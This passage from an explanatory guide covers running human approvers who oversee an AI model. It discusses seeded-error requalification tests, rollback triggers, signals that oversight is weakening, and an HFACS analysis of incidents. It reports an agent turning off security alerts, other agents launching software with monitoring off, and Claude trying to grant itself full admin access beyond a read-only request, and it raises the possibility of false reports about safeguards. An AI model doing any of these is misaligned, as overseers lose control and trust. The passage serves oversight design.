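The short set keeps the same kinds of error and the same difficulty each time, but changes the folders, commands and requests so that approvers do not recognise the errors. At four errors a day, the set takes three and a half days to run. Approvers who still catch 98 per cent of harmful actions would pass about 97 per cent of the time, and those whose catch rate had fallen to 70 per cent would pass only about 5 per cent of the time. The set can reveal a large drop in the catch rate quickly, but it cannot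 confirm that approvers meet the 90 per cent requirement.

Full requalification requires approvers to catch at least 45 of 46 seeded errors, which takes 12 days at the same rate. The company also has to run the new version repeatedly from saved starting points, attempt forbidden actions to test its permissions, time how long approvers take to stop it, and recalculate their workload. The company should do as much of this as possible on a copy of its systems. During the 12 days of live testing, the assistant should make only changes that the company can undo.

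The board should compare each proposal with the last fully tested baseline, because a series of limited changes can add up to a broad one. In any case, it should require full requalification after six limited changes or a year. If a supplier withdraws a version without warning, the manager may have to use its replacement before the tests are finished. NASA handles such cases with a waiver, a documented agreement to release a project from a requirement. The desk's waiver should have an end date and narrower permissions for the assistant, so that the exception does not become the norm.

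Approvers need to know how an update affects their reviews, in addition to the new version's name and improvements. A useful notice might read: "The assistant now combines small commands into scripts. Its description covers the main purpose but may leave out deletions. Open every script before deciding. We have not yet tested it during month-end payroll." An approver who forgets to open a script could let a harmful one through, so the notice must come with a demonstration and practice.

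Before the switch, the company should decide what would make it return to the previous version. Reasons should include failing either test, any serious action that gets past the assistant's permissions, and a false report about whether a safeguard is running. Workload can also be a reason. Two approvers who spend six minutes on each escalation reach the 70 per cent ceiling at 14 escalations an hour. The desk expects 12, so a new model that raised the escalated share from 2 per cent to 2.4 per cent would put them over that limit. The manager could pause some sessions while deciding whether to go back.

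The company can return to the old version only if the supplier still offers it and the company has kept the matching instructions, tools and rules. Returning does not undo changes the new version has already made, and it may bring back a security flaw that the update had fixed. If the old version is unavailable, the company can only narrow the assistant's permissions or stop using it until the tests are complete.

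### Signals to watch between tests

The desk needs to detect weakened oversight between scheduled tests. Its software already records most of the useful signals, but each has more than one possible explanation.

| Signal | Reassuring explanation | Worrying explanation | How to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approvers take less time | They know the systems better | They skim | Compare their results on seeded errors |
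| Approvers override fewer actions | The assistant makes fewer mistakes | They approve out of habit | Audit a random sample of allowed actions |
| Approvers miss more seeded errors | The errors have become harder | Attention or skill has declined | Repeat the earlier kinds of error |
| Fewer actions reach the desk | Employees have made fewer requests | Users have bypassed the prompts | Compare the queue with the record of every action that ran |

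Vorwerck reports an ambiguous signal from Gusto, where about 10 per cent of one team's session records since mid-May 2026 included an action that auto mode had blocked. Vorwerck treats this as evidence that the check is useful and doesn't slow legitimate tasks. The figure shows that the check was active, but someone would have to review the blocked actions to learn how many should have been blocked, and the allowed actions to learn what the check missed.

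Seeded errors are the most informative signal because the company knows the right answer. If the desk plants one each working day, three misses in 20 days could trigger the short test. Approvers who catch 98 per cent of seeded errors would trigger it by chance less than 1 per cent of the time, while approvers whose catch rate had fallen to 80 per cent would trigger it about four times in five. A month is too long to wait straight after a model change, so the change has its own test.

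Approvers may reasonably object that this is surveillance. A record of every decision, timed to the second, can show who took a long break or had a bad week, and a manager could use it for purposes unrelated to safety. People who feel watched may also become less willing to admit mistakes, and the desk's work depends on their doing so. The company can limit the intrusion by reporting review times only for the whole team, deleting the detailed records after a set period and agreeing the rules with approvers in advance. For seeded errors, however, it needs each person's results. Those should go to a trainer first and lead to more practice, or to a pause in approving, before they affect anyone's pay.

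The other objection is that people learn to satisfy the measure. Approvers told to spend longer on reviews can leave a prompt open while they read something else, and approvers told to override more often can reject harmless actions. Setting targets for review time and override rate therefore does more harm than good, though the company can still investigate when either changes suddenly.

### Sorting the causes of an incident

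The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) requires investigators to look beyond the easiest explanations for a failure, such as a careless approver or a misbehaving model. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed it for US naval aviation, drawing on the psychologist James Reason's argument that accidents combine mistakes by front-line staff with weaknesses that managers and designers created earlier. The first of its four levels, unsafe acts, covers errors and rule violations by the people doing the work. Preconditions include fatigue, poor communication and badly designed equipment. Unsafe supervision includes poor planning and failure to correct a known problem. Organisational influences include budgets, culture and procedures.

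The table applies these levels to the OpenAI agent that turned off security alerts on 3 October 2026, after someone told it not to send messages during a Slack search.

| HFACS level | What the public account supports | What an investigator would still have to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | No clear human error; the instruction about messages was an ordinary one | Did anyone see or approve the command that turned off the alerts? |
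| Preconditions | The agent had enough access to turn off a safeguard | Would the person's screen have shown that the alerts were off? |
| Unsafe supervision | Possibly a failure to correct a known problem, since OpenAI had seen other agents launch software with monitoring off | Did supervisors know about those cases before 3 October? |
| Organisational influences | Possibly a weak process for granting access | Who decided what the agent could change, and had anyone analysed the risk? |

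The analysis suggests remedies that would work no matter who gave the instruction, such as removing the agent's power to change security alerts. It also shows that an account of an agent's behaviour reveals little about the organisation. Anthropic's account of three actions that auto mode blocked internally has the same limitation. In one case, an employee asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. The account covers the request, the attempted action and the block, but not who had given Claude the power to assign that role. The desk should collect that information after near misses as well as after harm, while people still remember it.

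HFACS has no suitable category for the agent's own actions. If a human engineer had turned off the alerts, an investigator would class it as a decision error or a violation, depending on whether the engineer knew the rule. But those categories explain acts through human perception, skill and motives. The nearest category for an agent is the "technological environment", a precondition that treats it as equipment, like a confusing dial. That category doesn't cover the instruction the agent misapplied, the reasons it generated or any false report it made afterwards.

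The desk can add a separate record for the assistant's conduct. It should contain the full baseline, the action, the instruction that came closest to authorising it, and the assistant's explanation, marked as unverified. Investigators should then rerun the session repeatedly and record how often the behaviour returns. If it returns in three of 25 runs with the current version and in none with the previous one, the control board has some reason to restore the previous version, though a difference this small could be due to chance. If both versions do it equally often, changing the model will not help, and the board should look at the permissions and instructions instead.
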